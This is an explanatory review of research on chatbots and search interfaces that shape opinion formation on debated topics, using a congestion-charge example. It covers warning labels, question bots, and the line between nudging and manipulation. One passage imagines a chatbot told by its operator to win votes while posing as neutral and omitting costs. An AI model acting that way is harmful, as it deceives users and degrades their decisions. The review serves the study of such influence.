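# Chatbots that help people form opinions during web search: how they are designed, what they do to users' views, and when help becomes nudging

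## Searching the web to form an opinion, and what counts as a nudge

People use search engines to form opinions as well as to look up facts. Opinion formation means gathering and weighing information to reach, revise or strengthen a view. It is hardest on debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist, where informed people disagree because their values, interests or readings of the evidence differ. Chatbots now appear alongside search results on these topics or replace them. Some answer the user's questions, while others ask the user questions or argue for one side.

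Suppose a city will soon vote on a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours, and one resident has no firm view. She types "congestion charge effects" into a conventional search engine and skims the titles and extracts on the results page. She opens the council's page, a shopkeepers' petition and a newspaper report from a city that already has a charge. The shopkeepers and the newspaper disagree about what happens to trade, so she returns to the results and opens a fourth page. After an hour she leans towards voting yes.

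With a chatbot, she types the same words and reads four paragraphs that already combine material from the council, the shopkeepers and the newspaper, with links to each. She asks "what about people who work nights?", reads two more paragraphs, and leans towards yes after six minutes.

A different question, a different selection of material, or different wording in what she read could have led her to another view. If she had typed "congestion charge harm to shops", she would have asked a one-sided question, which is a query worded so that its answer will mostly support one side. When she uses a results page, she words the query, the engine ranks the pages, she picks among them, and authors with different interests write the text. The chatbot does both the selecting and the writing, and it may also reword her question.

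Ordinary search results are not a neutral baseline, though. Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) describe in *Responsible Opinion Formation on Debated Topics in Web Search* how bias can enter at each stage of a search. The people who write web pages don't represent the public as a whole, and a search engine's index can leave documents out. Search engines mostly rank results to satisfy users, which may have little to do with covering a dispute. Users focus mostly on the top few results, and their attitudes tend to shift towards the side those results favour.

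### From query to written answer

In conversational search, the user asks a chatbot questions and gets a written answer, often drawn from retrieved pages, instead of a list of links. *A Survey of Conversational Search* (Mo, Mao and colleagues, 2024) divides it into query reformulation, clarification, retrieval and response generation.

Reformulation fills in what people leave out in conversation. In the survey's example, a user asks what information retrieval is and then asks for "some of its famous scholars". A conventional engine treats the second question as a new query, cannot tell what "its" refers to, and returns irrelevant results. A conversational system uses the earlier question to write a query that makes sense on its own. It would turn the resident's line about people who work nights into something like "effect of congestion charge on night-shift workers", and the system need not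 show her the new version. Some developers train the rewriting model by rewarding it when its queries improve retrieval. That reward measures relevance but not whether the retrieved passages cover more than one side.

If the user's request is ambiguous, the system may ask a clarifying question before it searches, such as whether she means the effect on traffic or on household budgets. Even this question draws her attention to two aspects of the topic and leaves others out.

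To retrieve passages, the system either searches a collection with the rewritten query or converts the whole conversation into a numerical representation and finds passages with similar representations. A re-ranking step then puts the most relevant passages first, and a language model uses them to write the answer. The model must choose a format, handle conflicts between the passages and what it learned in training, and attach the right citation to each claim. Mo and colleagues consider all three problems unsolved. Large language models increasingly perform several of these steps together, so the stages are less separate in current products than in theory. When the user asks a follow-up question, the cycle repeats with the first answer as part of the context, so a slant in that answer can carry over into the next query.

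With a chatbot, the resident no longer has to choose which links to open. That choice involves several judgements, including who published a page, whether its title sounds partisan, whether two results contradict each other, and whether she has read enough. She can still make these judgements by opening the chatbot's citations.

Evidence from Google Search suggests that many people don't go on to the sources when they see an AI summary. In early 2026, researchers recruited over 1,000 users to install a browser extension and randomly assigned them to Google Search with its AI summaries, called AI Overviews, or to a version without them. They report on ProMarket that when a summary appeared, it cut clicks on unpaid links to other sites by 39.8 percent and raised the number of searches with no click by 34.5 percent. Pew Research Center, in an observational study, found that users who saw a summary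 clicked a conventional result in 8 percent of visits, about half the rate of those who did not. The randomized experiment is better evidence that the summaries themselves cause the drop. However, both studies cover searches in general rather than searches on debated topics. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of engagement because, as Rieger and colleagues point out, people often read titles and extracts without clicking. The figures show that fewer people reach the sources, but they don't measure whether people think less as a result.

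### Responsible opinion formation

Judging whether any of this helps or harms requires some idea of how to form an opinion well. *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2024) takes its standard from the epistemologist Hilary Kornblith, who argued that responsible beliefs come from actively gathering evidence and critically evaluating it. For people searching the web, this means engaging thoroughly with results that express different viewpoints, then combining what they find with what they already knew.

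The standard concerns conduct, so two people can both meet it and vote differently on the congestion charge. It also doesn't require equal space for every side. Rieger and colleagues warn in their research agenda that balancing those who accept climate change against those who deny it can create a false picture of an open debate. They also cite research in which strongly opinionated people who saw only opposing views became more firmly attached to their own. The desirable amount of viewpoint diversity may depend on the topic and the person.

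Few searchers behave this way, partly because it is hard work. Searchers have to explore without knowing what they are missing, and a debated topic can threaten beliefs they care about. People save effort with mental shortcuts. A common one is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and favour information that fits what they already believe.

Confirmation bias can enter at every stage of a search. A commuter who already resents the congestion charge may type a query about the harm it does, open the shopkeepers' petition rather than the council's air-quality data, and, if he does read the data, find reasons to discount it. Time pressure may make the bias stronger. A chatbot removes most of his opportunity to pick only links that support his view, but bias can still affect how he words the question and interprets the answer, and each follow-up question lets him ask again for the evidence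 he prefers.

### Nudge, boost, persuasion and manipulation

A designer can influence the commuter in several ways, whether to help him or to use him. One is a nudge, a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts behaviour while forbidding nothing and leaving incentives much the same. The idea comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) repeats their example, in which putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge but banning junk food does not. A chatbot nudges the commuter if it places a follow-up question about air quality under its answer, which he can send with one tap, and leaves him free to type something else.

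Thaler and Sunstein's wording covers any feature of a situation that has such an effect, whether or not anyone intended it. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, object that this overlooks responsibility, and they reserve the word for intentional attempts at influence. The difference matters for chatbots because an assistant can have a slant, meaning that its answers consistently favor one side of a debated topic, without anyone having planned it. Under Hansen and Jespersen's definition, an unplanned slant is not a nudge, however much it influences people.

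A boost builds a person's own skill at judging and leaves the use of that skill to them. In *Nudging and Boosting*, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) contrast this with a nudge and add that the aim of a boost has to be open, since it works only if the person cooperates. They also offer an empirical test, which is that behaviour should revert when a nudge is removed, while the effect of a successful long-term boost should persist. One example of a boost is training in lateral reading, professional fact-checkers' habit of looking up what others write about a source before studying the source itself. A chatbot could walk the commuter through this once, using the shopkeepers' petition, and leave the next source to him. Koralus (2025) proposes something similar in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, where the alternative to nudging is an assistant that would ask questions and leave the judgement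 to the user.

Persuasion here means changing someone's view by offering reasons they can inspect and reject, so it succeeds only if the reasons survive their scrutiny. A chatbot is persuading when it says it will argue for the charge and then gives its arguments with sources. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call this "rational persuasion" and use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at belief or behaviour, including manipulation.

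Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often by staying hidden. Suppose a chatbot's operator has told it to win votes for the charge, and it presents itself as a neutral guide while leaving out what the charge would cost the commuter. Most people would call that manipulation, but a definition that fits every case has been hard to find. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) treats hidden influence as central, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, which allows for open manipulation too.

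*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) explains the problems with two obvious tests for manipulation. The first is whether the influence is hidden. Many researchers doubt that it has to be, since a person may see that a chatbot is trying to make them feel guilty and still give in. The second is whether the influence bypasses rational deliberation. This test is too broad, because people routinely accept testimony from sources they trust without consciously reasoning about it, and that is hardly manipulation. Anyone who reads a chatbot's answer without opening the citations is doing something similar.

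El-Sayed and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulative outputs as those that exploit biases or misrepresent information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They concede that manipulation is hard to separate out in practice because many conversations mix it with sound reasons. Akbulut and colleagues build on this account by distinguishing harm in the process from harm in the outcome, so they consider an attempt to manipulate someone harmful even when it fails. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

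### Sorting nudges by how they work

Hansen and Jespersen classify nudges by whether they are automatic or reflective and whether they are transparent. An automatic nudge works through habit or least effort, while a reflective nudge works by prompting thought. A nudge is transparent if the person could reasonably be expected to work out its purpose and how it works from encountering it. *23 Ways to Nudge* (Caraban, Karapanos and colleagues, 2019) adapted the resulting grid for interface design. The table gives its label and example for each cell, followed by a chatbot version for the congestion charge.

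| | Transparent | Not transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective | Prompts reflective choice. "Look right" painted on London streets. A chatbot adds a note that all its sources oppose the charge. | Manipulates choice. An irrelevant extra option makes another look better. A chatbot slips a far costlier scheme into the comparison so that the charge seems cheap. |
| Automatic | Influences behaviour. A change to the default option. A chatbot folds some sources away, with a visible line explaining why. | Manipulates behaviour. A rearranged cafeteria gives healthy food prominence. A chatbot always puts the arguments for the charge first and never mentions it. |

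Changing a default can be either a transparent or a non-transparent nudge. Hansen and Jespersen count a printer that switches to double-sided printing as transparent, because people are bound to notice, and a change in the default for organ donation as non-transparent, because hardly anyone does. They accept that some nudges won't fit any category. Reflective nudges also have a practical drawback, because reading a warning takes effort and tired searchers fall back on shortcuts. Rieger and colleagues raise this worry about warning labels on search results, which they tested both with and without hiding the results.

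The evidence that interface nudges work is uneven. Caraban and colleagues reviewed 71 papers and found 23 mechanisms, including repositioning options, hiding them and suggesting alternatives. In one study, moving the most secure wireless networks to the top of a list had no effect until the researchers also colour-coded them. In another, showing search results in a grid instead of a ranked list led people to rely more on cues about the source and less on position. Of the 50 studies that tested a nudge in isolation, only 18 lasted longer than a day.

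### What a study can measure

Search effort, measured in minutes spent, queries typed and pages opened, is the easiest outcome to record, but it is unclear whether less effort is better. The resident's six minutes with the chatbot may mean that it spared her some tedious reading, or that she did not evaluate what she read.

Breadth of perspectives is separate from the balance between for and against. A perspective is one aspect of a topic that a well-informed opinion should consider. For the congestion charge, these would include air quality, trade, bus funding and the cost to people on low wages. Someone could read five pages for the charge and five against, all of them about trade, and find only one perspective. Studies that label material only as for or against will miss this lack of breadth. It also matters whether a study counts the perspectives in an answer or those the user can name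 afterwards.

Change of stance is usually measured as the difference between a person's ratings before and after an interaction. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, used a scale from 0 to 100. They call their measure persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy because the scale can't distinguish shifts produced by sound arguments from those produced by manipulative ones. They also found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's ratings changed. A large shift therefore doesn't prove manipulation, and a person whose rating stays the same may still have learned a great deal and found that their view held up.

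Most people care about the accuracy or quality of the final view, which is also the hardest thing to score. Some of the congestion-charge dispute has checkable answers, such as whether traffic fell in cities that introduced one. How to weigh better air quality against a cleaner's wages has no checkable answer, so a researcher can at best assess how well someone's reasons fit the facts and whether they understand the other side. The resident's hour with the links and her six minutes with the chatbot get the same score on a stance scale, because both end with her leaning towards yes. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask her why the shopkeepers object.

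## Experiments with warning labels and hidden results on search pages

The commuter who resents the congestion charge can open the shopkeepers' petition and skip the council's air-quality data. A search engine could warn him about this habit or make the petition harder to open. Rieger and colleagues tested both approaches in two preregistered studies, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data. They took the idea from social networks that put warnings on posts likely to contain misinformation and cover those posts until the user asks to see them.

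### Hiding results behind a warning

The first study used four debated topics: whether milk is healthy, whether homework is beneficial, whether people should become vegetarian and whether students should have to wear uniforms. Participants rated their agreement on a seven-point scale, and the researchers gave each of them a topic they held a firm view on. Participants then imagined that a conversation had made them curious about the topic. They saw twelve search results in random order, six that supported their view and six that opposed it, and could open as many as they liked with no time limit.

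One group saw a regular search page. For a second group, warnings covered the four results that agreed most strongly with the participant's view. Each warning explained the risk of confirmation bias and advised choosing another result. To see the covered result, participants had to click a button confirming that they knew the risk. A third group got the same warnings on four randomly chosen results, so about half of the warnings were wrong.

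The analysis covered 282 people. On the regular page, 58 percent of clicks went to results that matched their views. When warnings covered those results, the share fell to 34 percent. The effect size was f = 0.35, where 0.25 is usually considered medium and 0.40 large. With random warnings, the share was 55 percent, about the same as on the regular page.

That last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because random warnings cover both sides about equally, so people could avoid every covered result without changing the balance of their clicks. A better test is whether they avoided covered results even when the warning was wrong. People who read the warning and think about their own bias have no reason to skip a result that contradicts them, whereas people who want to save effort will skip anything that needs an extra click, whatever the warning says. Participants avoided the covered results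 in both groups, which suggests that effort mattered more than judgement. It also means that whoever decides what to cover could steer readers for other purposes.

The random condition doesn't fully explain why participants failed to catch false warnings, though. Each warning hid the search result, so participants had to click a button to check whether the warning was right. Those who trusted the warning and followed its advice would have behaved the same way as those who didn't bother to click, so we can't tell from the study how many participants had each reason.

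### Separating the label from the hiding

Rieger and colleagues designed the second study to test the label on its own. They kept the three earlier conditions and added two in which labeled results stayed fully visible, with the label placed either on results that agreed with the participant or on random ones. The topics stayed the same, but the search results were new. The table gives the average share of clicks on results that took the participant's side in four of the five conditions.

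| Results page | First study (282 people) | Second study (307 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular page | 58% | 53% |
| Labels on agreeing results, nothing hidden | Not tested | 41% |
| Labels on agreeing results, with hiding | 34% | 34% |
| Labels on random results, with hiding | 55% | 56% |

Labelled results made up a third of the page. They drew 24 percent of clicks when they were visible and 12 percent when they were hidden. Among the people shown pages with hidden results, 56 percent never revealed any.

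Rieger and colleagues conclude from this that a label alone lets people choose to read less of what they already agree with, while hiding results risks manipulating them. They had designed the hiding as a transparent nudge under Hansen and Jespersen's classification, but argue that it may not be transparent to people who never engage with the warning. They recommend labels or boosts instead of hiding.

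The 56 percent figure supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the warning advised people to choose another result, and those who never pressed the button may have read that advice and followed it. When the warnings covered agreeing results, 48 percent of people never revealed one, compared with 65 percent when the warnings covered random results. Perhaps people who saw mostly opposing results went looking for one they agreed with.

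The researchers also expected thinking style to matter. They measured it with three puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. In one, a toothbrush and toothpaste cost $2.50 together, and the toothbrush costs $2.00 more than the toothpaste. The tempting answer is that the toothpaste costs 50 cents, but it costs 25. Of those who got at most one puzzle right, 68 percent never revealed a hidden result, compared with 47 percent of the others. This fits the idea that hiding works mainly on people who don't stop to think. However, the planned test of how often each group pressed the button gave p = .014, which missed the study's threshold of p < .005.

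### How well the numbers support labels alone

The threshold was that strict because the second study tested ten hypotheses. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. With ten tests, there is a fair chance that at least one p-value will fall below the usual .05 by luck, so the researchers divided .05 by ten. Two of their main claims look less secure by that standard.

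The first claim is that labels alone reduce clicks on results that agree with the user's view. Labels with hiding differed from the regular page at p = .004. With labels alone, the share of clicks on agreeing results fell from 53 to 41 percent, but Rieger and colleagues report no p-value for that drop. The published averages and group sizes imply a value above .1 on the same test, which adjusts for comparisons among all five groups. Testing only that pair would give roughly .02. The drop is therefore a promising trend that the study was too small to confirm. It is also modest, at about a third of a click per participant, since participants opened fewer than three results on average.

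The second claim is that people can tell a wrong label from a right one as long as they can see the result. If so, the gap between hidden and visible results should be larger when the labels are random than when they are accurate. It was, but the difference (p = .02) also missed the threshold. The researchers had planned the sample size to detect medium effects, and this one was small (f = 0.15), so the miss doesn't show that the claim is false. Still, the claim remains unsettled, and the contrast between support and manipulation depends heavily on it.

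There is better evidence that hiding results steers people. The difference between 12 and 24 percent of clicks on labelled results was significant at p < .001, and the effect of hiding on agreeing clicks appeared in both studies. Much of this effect may not require reflection. With the four most agreeable results covered, two agreeing and six opposing results remained in view. A person clicking at random among these eight would have chosen agreeing results 25 percent of the time, compared with the 34 percent observed.

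It is also debatable whether the interventions moved people in the right direction. Half the results on each page agreed with the participant, so 53 percent on the regular page was already close to an even split. Labels with hiding left people further from an even split than the regular page did. Rieger and colleagues accept that nobody knows the right proportion. They contrast this with misinformation, where designers at least know they want people to see less of it.

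Changing what people clicked had no detectable effect on how much their attitudes changed across the five conditions (p = .18). On average, participants moved 0.84 of a point towards the other side. People who opened no results, whom the researchers left out of the main analysis, moved by 1.01 points. They may have learned something from the titles and extracts. Some of the movement may also be noise, because participants were selected for their strong ratings and had much more room to move towards the middle than away from it.

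The researchers excluded 174 of the 481 people they recruited for the second study, including 88 who spent less than a minute on the results page and 53 who opened nothing. These people had already seen their version of the page, so if hidden results made some of them give up, excluding them removed part of the effect. There is no obvious sign that this happened, since the five final groups were similar in size, from 53 to 67 people. But the exclusions left out hurried searchers, the people one would expect to choose whatever takes the least effort.

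The case against hiding results is stronger than the case for warning labels. A larger replication with only three conditions (a regular page, accurate labels and random labels) would test whether labels help.

### Prompting better searches without hiding anything

An earlier approach changed the suggested queries instead of the search results. In *Query Priming for Promoting Critical Thinking in Web Search*, Yamamoto and Yamamoto (2018) added words that people associate with critical thinking, such as "comparison" or "verification", to the suggestions a search engine makes as someone types. A Japanese paper by the same researchers, *批判的なウェブ検索を促進する クエリプライミング* (山本 and 山本, 2019), describes the experiment in detail. They recruited 118 people, 55 of them university graduates, and asked them to use the web to research questions with several competing answers, such as whether cinnamon helps with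 diabetes. For eight tasks, the search engine showed either eight ordinary suggestions or four ordinary ones and four with the added words. For the last two tasks, it showed no suggestions.

People who saw the added words went back to the list of results more often. The average number of views per task rose from 4.7 to 6.1 among graduates and from 4.1 to 4.9 among non-graduates. Only graduates made more queries and submitted more pages as evidence for their answers. Yamamoto and Yamamoto suggest that graduates had already learned critical thinking at university and the added words prompted them to use it. If so, the method would be less helpful to people without that training, who need more help.

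The idea for query priming came from a 1996 experiment in which words associated with old age made people walk more slowly, a result that other researchers have struggled to reproduce. Query priming might work without an unconscious effect, because clicking a suggestion such as "cinnamon diabetes verification" runs another query. The researchers left open whether the extra searching led to more accurate answers. They saw some signs that the effect continued in the last two tasks, but Yamamoto (2019) said that the evidence for a lasting effect was insufficient in the project's final report, *情報精査への動機づけを行う情報検索インタラクションに関する研究*.

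A boost ought to last longer. In *From Potential to Practice*, Rieger, Bredius and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen intellectual humility, the awareness that one's knowledge is limited and one's opinions may be wrong. One group read a short text about its benefits, another filled in a questionnaire about their own humility, and a third did both. In a preliminary study with 240 people, all three exercises raised self-rated humility by 0.2 to 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. A control questionnaire about technology had no effect.

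In the main study, 299 people with strong opinions received the same exercises just before they searched. The exercises made no detectable difference to which side's results people opened (p = .81), or to how many results they opened, how far down the list they went and how long they spent (p = .84). The researchers suggest that a familiar-looking results page triggers habits such as trusting whatever comes first. It is also possible that people who have just read that humility is good rate themselves as humbler without becoming so.

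There may have been little bias to correct. The page alternated between agreeing, opposing and neutral results, so random clicks would have landed on agreeing ones about a third of the time. The actual share was between 32 and 38 percent in every group. The researchers acknowledge that this layout may have kept confirmation bias low, so the study is a poor guide to the effect of humility exercises on a page where most results favor one side.

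The order of the results did affect which ones people clicked. When a neutral result came first, 26 percent of clicks went to agreeing results, compared with 41 percent when an agreeing result came first and 38 percent when an opposing one did. Clicks on the top result may explain part of this drop, since each click on a neutral result lowers the share of agreeing clicks. But a click on an opposing result lowers it too, and putting an opposing result first had no similar effect. The researchers had not planned this comparison and say it needs replicating.

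### Firm attitudes and the order of results

Rieger, Kulane and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Web Search on Debated Topics*, studied ranking more directly. They asked 255 people to find arguments for a mock debate about either whether abortion should be legal or whether obesity is a disease. Some saw ten results with the first six on their own side, others saw ten with the first six on the opposing side, and the rest saw results that alternated between the two sides.

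Participants gave 72 percent of their clicks to results that agreed with them when those results were at the top, 60 percent on the alternating page, and 28 percent when opposing results were at the top, even though only two of the ten results on that last page agreed with them and these were in the last two places. A favourable ranking therefore reinforced people's preferences, while people partly resisted an unfavourable one. Confirmation bias was strongest in people with strong attitudes, who gave 66 percent of their clicks to their own side, compared with 42 percent for people with weak attitudes. People who knew little about the topic also favoured their own side more than people who knew a lot.

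Ranking had no clear effect on opinions. Of the people who saw opposing results first, 4 percent switched to the opposing view, compared with 12 percent of those who saw agreeing results first. Earlier experiments had found that ranking does shift opinions, including people's choice of election candidate. The researchers suggest that views on debated topics often rest on moral values and are harder to change than a preference between candidates. Their study had only 13 undecided people on the two lopsided pages, far too few to show how ranking affects someone like the resident with no firm view on the congestion charge.

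People who began with strong attitudes changed them by 0.08 points on average, compared with 0.79 for people with weak attitudes. In the label studies, by contrast, participants with strong attitudes moved by most of a point. The choice of topic may explain the difference, as people probably hold their views on school uniforms less firmly than their views on abortion. People who clicked more on their own side also changed their minds less, but the study can't show which caused which. It was exploratory and set no significance threshold, so its patterns are best treated as hypotheses for a larger study.

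### What carries over to chatbots

In the label studies, every hidden result was marked by a visible box with a button, and more than half of the people who saw these boxes never pressed one. A chatbot can leave out material without showing that it has done so. If its re-ranking step drops the council's air-quality report, or the language model doesn't use it, the commuter can't tell from the answer that a source is missing, or how many are. He would have to guess that something was left out and ask for it. If one extra click is enough to put people off, having to guess and ask should put off more of them, although none of these experiments measured this.

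Rieger (2024) argues in *Striving for Responsible Opinion Formation in Web Search on Debated Topics* that blending several sources into one continuous text makes people more inclined to rely on the search engine instead of comparing sources themselves. Systems can also select results that widen what people read, though in either case users don't see the selection being made. Leung and Urminsky (2025) found in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* that broader results from a search engine or chatbot can encourage people to update their beliefs.

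In the ranking study, people who disliked the top results could scroll down until they found results they preferred. A chatbot's answer has no lower-ranked results, so the commuter can't escape a slant as easily and has to write another question.

Warning labels also don't transfer neatly from search pages to chatbot answers. On a results page, a label can influence which source someone opens. In a written answer, the reader sees the label and the material together, so a researcher can't judge the label's effect by counting clicks and would have to find out what the reader took from the answer.

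The random condition is worth copying in tests of chatbots, however. A chatbot could collapse some of its sources under a note saying that they all support the user's existing view, and the note would be false for a randomly chosen half of users. The titles would have to stay visible so that careful readers could notice the error. If users left the sources collapsed just as often when the note was false, the designers could not claim that the note helped users think.

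## Experiments with chatbots that ask questions or hint at missing views

A warning label may discourage a commuter from opening another page about the harm a congestion charge does, but it won't help him notice what he hasn't considered, such as whether the money would pay for better buses. A chatbot could ask him about the buses and let him look for the answer himself.

Okuse and Yamamoto (2023) built a chatbot of this kind to sit beside a page of search results, and described it in *Search as Learning with Chatbot* and, in English, in *Chatbot to Facilitate Opinion Formation in Web Search* (2023). They started from the premise that many searchers give up because they don't know what to look for. Earlier designers had tried progress gauges that filled up as people read about each part of a topic. People read about more parts, but filling the gauges became their goal, and they did not detectably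 learn more. Okuse and Yamamoto hoped that a question would give people a reason to search that was related to the topic.

### How the question bot picks its questions

The user sees ordinary search results with a chat panel on the right, and a box for writing an opinion. The system has a list of perspectives on the topic and uses the pages the user opens to guess which perspectives they have explored. It searches for the topic combined with each perspective, keeps the top 30 results of each search, and assigns each page to the perspective whose search ranks it highest. For example, if a page comes first for "congestion charge air quality", third for "congestion charge trade" and fifth for "congestion charge buses", the system counts it as a page about air quality.

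The bot asks a question when the user first opens a page on a perspective, to encourage deeper thought about it. Each time the user adds 100 Japanese characters (very roughly 50 English words) to the draft opinion, the bot also asks about a perspective the user doesn't seem to have explored.

Okuse and Yamamoto illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade treaty between countries around the Pacific. When she opens a page about its benefits, the bot asks what the treaty's pros and cons are, so that she has the drawbacks in mind while she reads. She opens no pages about intellectual property, so when she later starts writing, the bot waits until she has written 100 characters and asks what she thinks of how the treaty handles it. She can search for an answer, reply in the chat or carry on writing.

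The sorting rule assigns each page to only one perspective. If a newspaper report covers traffic, trade and air quality, the bot may therefore ask about a topic the user has just read about. The rule also counts a perspective as explored as soon as the user opens a page on it, even if she closes the page at once. Okuse and Yamamoto accept that the rule can't reliably identify what someone is looking into.

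### More searching, but on tasks with no sides

A January 2023 experiment recruited 200 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and analysed data from 176. Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot that asked questions, a plain list of perspectives beside the search results, or an ordinary search page. They searched for as long as they liked and wrote at least 200 characters.

| Average per person | Question bot | List of perspectives | Ordinary search |
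|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 1,424 seconds | 1,061 seconds | 1,171 seconds |
| Queries | 2.37 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| Pages opened | 5.84 | 4.50 | 4.12 |

The bot's users did more than the ordinary searchers on all three measures. The 95 percent interval for each effect excluded zero, though only just for time. The list had no clear effect on any of the measures.

Comparing the bot with the list tests the simplest explanation, that people search more once they know which perspectives exist. Okuse and Yamamoto compared each design only with ordinary search, so they don't show directly that the bot outperformed the list. But a rough calculation from their averages and standard deviations, assuming groups of about equal size, suggests that the bot did better on all three measures.

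Perhaps the questions worked because they came when people could act on them. They may also have made people feel that someone was waiting for an answer. One participant wrote that searching to learn is usually solitary, and that the bot made it feel as if another person were there. Or the participants, who were paid and had just read an explanation of the bot, may have thought they were supposed to do what it suggested. If so, people using it at home might ignore it. We also can't tell from the experiment which kind of question mattered, because everyone with the bot could receive both.

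The tasks are a bigger problem because they weren't for-or-against questions. Participants had to describe either the best way to prevent air pollution or their ideal trip to Vietnam. Unlike someone planning a holiday, the commuter has a position to defend, so he might take a question about air quality as a hint that he is wrong and refuse to look into it. The trade treaty was only an illustration, and no participant used the bot to decide about it.

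The results also measure effort. Okuse and Yamamoto point out that the extra queries could mean people looked at more perspectives or explored one in more depth. Neither guarantees a better opinion, and the behavioural results can't show whether the opinions people wrote were better.

The bot responded to every reply with a thumbs-up emoji, so a participant who wrote something mistaken got the same response as one who had thought hard. One participant wanted an answer in words. Another said that dealing with questions while writing took extra effort, and Okuse and Yamamoto conclude that counting characters is a poor way to decide when to ask them. It might be better to ask when the writer pauses, or before they start writing.

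### Answers that leave out the reasons

In *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, Yamamoto (2024) tried to make users want to ask their own questions, rather than having the chatbot ask them. His chatbot gave incomplete answers, an idea he borrowed from television cliffhangers. Psychologists have found that people often feel an urge to finish a task they have started, and he hoped that an incomplete answer would create a similar urge.

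Yamamoto's "suggestive ending" adds a hint to an ordinary answer. For the congestion charge, the chatbot might say that some nurses would favour the charge "for one reason or another" and that some shopkeepers would oppose it "for a certain reason". The commuter has to ask to learn the reasons. Yamamoto calls this an implicit boost, although withholding reasons to make people curious also looks like a nudge.

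He tested four chatbots, all running on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model:

- A plain bot only answered questions.
- A summarising bot added one line on a supporter's view and one on an opponent's.
- A suggestive bot mentioned a supporter and an opponent without giving their reasons.
- A fourth bot gave the same hint with links that people could click to read those reasons.

Yamamoto recruited 300 people in August 2023 and analysed data from 282. Each participant considered three proposals taken from Japanese school debates and imagined that the city council wanted to know whether they supported each one. Everyone started with the same question, a request for an overview of the proposal, and the suggestive bot gave its hint only in reply to that question. The researchers had collected a set of perspectives on each proposal, and they measured what share of these each written opinion covered.

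| Average per task | Plain | Summaries | Hint | Hint with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 567 seconds | 532 seconds | 680 seconds | 574 seconds |
| Questions asked | About 3.5 | About 3.5 | 4.27 | 4.96 |
| Perspectives covered | 42.1% | 47.1% | 47.0% | No significant difference from plain |

Adding a one-sentence hint made people work harder. They spent almost two minutes longer on each task than people with the plain bot, asked more questions and wrote opinions that were about 13 percent longer.

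The evidence on breadth is weaker. People who got the hint covered significantly more perspectives than people with the plain bot, and Yamamoto concludes that hints encourage people to consider various viewpoints while summaries don't. But people who got summaries covered just as many perspectives on average as those who got the hint. Their result didn't differ significantly from the plain bot's, but that can happen when a group is smaller or its scores vary more, and it doesn't show that the hint worked better than the summaries. People with summaries also spent about two and a half minutes less on each task. If the goal is breadth, this experiment gives designers no good reason to withhold the arguments.

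Even the difference between the hint and the plain bot is less certain than the published p-value implies. The 282 participants completed 846 tasks, and the reported tests appear to treat these as 846 independent results. But one person's three opinions are likely to resemble each other, since some people consistently write more than others, so the study contains less information than 846 independent results would. The difference is also small: it would be about half a perspective on a proposal with ten listed perspectives.

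The links led participants to ask more questions, mostly by clicking rather than typing. On average, they clicked about three and a half links per task and typed two questions themselves. One participant said they hadn't thought of new questions and had relied on the links. Another first decided which side to take, then looked for data to support it. The links made both sides equally easy to reach, but participants could still read only one, and the extra questions didn't significantly broaden what they wrote.

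In a final questionnaire, 63 percent of those who saw hints, with or without links, said that they had considered various perspectives, compared with 35 percent of those with the plain bot. The opinions written by people who saw hints with links don't support this. The hint mentions supporters and opponents, so people may have learned from it how a careful decision-maker is supposed to describe the process. The same problem could affect other studies that rely on asking people whether a chatbot made them think.

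### Prompts for people who search with AI

Okuse and Yamamoto's participants still had to open web pages. Newer experiments add questions to AI search tools that write the answer for the user, who can stop after one reply.

In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (Singh, Guan and Rieh, 2025), 40 students used Perplexity, an AI search tool that cites its sources, to research how AI is affecting education. Half of them also received prompts about their own thinking. A researcher watched their screens and chose when to send each prompt, though the students thought software was sending them. For example, the researcher asked whether anything in the answer was unexpected or, when a student seemed stuck on a single viewpoint, which perspectives they might be missing.

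Students who received prompts searched for 4.9 topics on average, compared with 2.6 for the others (p = .006). Eighty percent of them pursued an idea with follow-up questions, compared with 50 percent of the others, but that result (p = .047) is less convincing because the researchers compared nine measures. Six of the 20 students without prompts finished within ten minutes, compared with one student who received prompts. Four of those six had entered only the assigned topic.

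The students rated the prompt about missing perspectives as the most helpful. One realised they had been writing only about benefits because Perplexity had mentioned only benefits. Others found that prompts interrupted them mid-thought. When asked to summarise what they had learned, one student got Perplexity to write a summary first.

Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026) automated the prompts in *MetaCues* and tested them on 146 people. The software sent a prompt about every two and a half minutes, waiting for a pause in the user's activity. Participants researched either whether to ban social media for under-16s or whether to let students listen to music during exams.

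The researchers measured breadth by converting each query into a numerical representation of its meaning and calculating the average distance of a person's queries from their midpoint. A higher score means more varied queries. On the music question, the score was 0.34 with prompts and 0.28 without (p = .045). On social media, the more controversial topic, the score was 0.26 with prompts and 0.23 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .27). People researching social media also made nearly the same number of queries with and without prompts.

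Singh and colleagues suggest that the prompts had less effect when the topic was social media because people had firmer views about it. This explanation is tentative because the study was small and a significant result on only one topic doesn't establish that the topics differ.

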